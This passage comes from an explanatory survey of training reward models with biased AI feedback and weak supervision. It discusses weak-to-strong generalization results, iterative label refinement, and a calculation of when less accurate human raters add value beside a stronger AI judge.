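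Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to training in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They compute the training loss on the AI's labels, measure how much the loss on the human-labeled pairs changes when AI labels replace the human ones, and subtract that change. They report that this method performs better than simple mixtures of human and AI labels in sentiment generation, summarization and dialogue, and nearly as well as training on human labels alone.

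The method assumes the human labels are right. If the human raters are less accurate than the AI, the method would shift the AI's labels toward the raters' mistakes. A developer in that position would need another source of correct answers, such as experts with more time.

### How far a strong model can exceed weak labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced an experiment for studying the extreme case, in which a model learns only from weak labels. A small model, the teacher, learns from correct labels and then labels new examples. A larger model, the student, learns only from the teacher's labels. Researchers compare the student with the teacher and with a copy of the larger model that learned from correct labels. The teacher stands in for people who supervise an AI that is more capable than they are.

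A student model can beat its teacher because it doesn't have to reproduce every label. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and its errors are random, the labels still point to the right rule on average, and a capable student can learn the rule without the errors. But a teacher model's mistakes usually follow patterns, which the student can learn too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, concludes that the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit the student, and that training the student too long makes it fit the teacher's mistakes.

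Recent results with reward models show modest gains. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used teachers with one to two billion parameters and students with eight billion. They tested each student on the kind of data it had learned from and on other datasets that also measured helpfulness or harmlessness. One student beat its teacher by 1.5 percentage points on its training dataset and by 0.5 points on another. A second student, trained on examples labeled by a more elaborate method, beat its teacher by 6 to 10 points on two other datasets but did almost 16 points worse than the teacher on its training dataset.

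Le and colleagues suggest that students drift toward features specific to the dataset they train on. They propose a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before training. Their method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but in one case the student was still 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on a new dataset.

Weak comparisons may also do more good when they are used to revise the training data than when they train the model directly. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), unreliable raters, including people working under time pressure, chose between an example answer in the training data and one the model had written. The data kept the chosen answer, and the model then trained again from scratch on the revised examples. This worked better than direct preference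 optimization on the same kind of comparisons.

### Adding weaker people to a strong AI judge

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of adding weaker human raters' labels to those of a stronger AI judge. Driss and colleagues come closest, but they added an AI's labels to human ones and measured success by human choices. A direct test would start with a fixed set of AI labels, add varying numbers of human labels, and compare the result with adding the same number of extra AI labels. The correct answers would have to come from experts who contributed nothing to the training data.

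The calculation for random errors gives no reason to expect people to win that comparison. If AI and human labels were as accurate as those in the DeepMind fact-checking study, the AI would be right 87.7% of the time and single human raters 75.1%. N AI labels would then be worth 0.57N. Adding N human labels on new sentences would raise this to 0.79N, but adding N more AI labels would raise it to 1.14N, probably at lower cost.

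People who are less accurate than the AI are therefore worth paying only if they correct mistakes that the AI makes consistently. Suppose an AI judge is always wrong on one kind of pair, which makes up 10% of the total, and always right on the rest, while people are right 70% of the time on every kind. If the developer spreads human labels evenly over all the pairs and weights every label equally, people must supply more than 71% of the labels, or more than two and a half for every AI label, before the reward model learns the right preference on that 10%.

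If the developer can identify the kind of pair the AI gets wrong, people need to label only those pairs, and their labels can replace the AI's. The reward model would then learn the right preference from raters who are 20 points less accurate than the AI overall. Finding those pairs is hard, because the AI may be confident in the mistakes it makes consistently.
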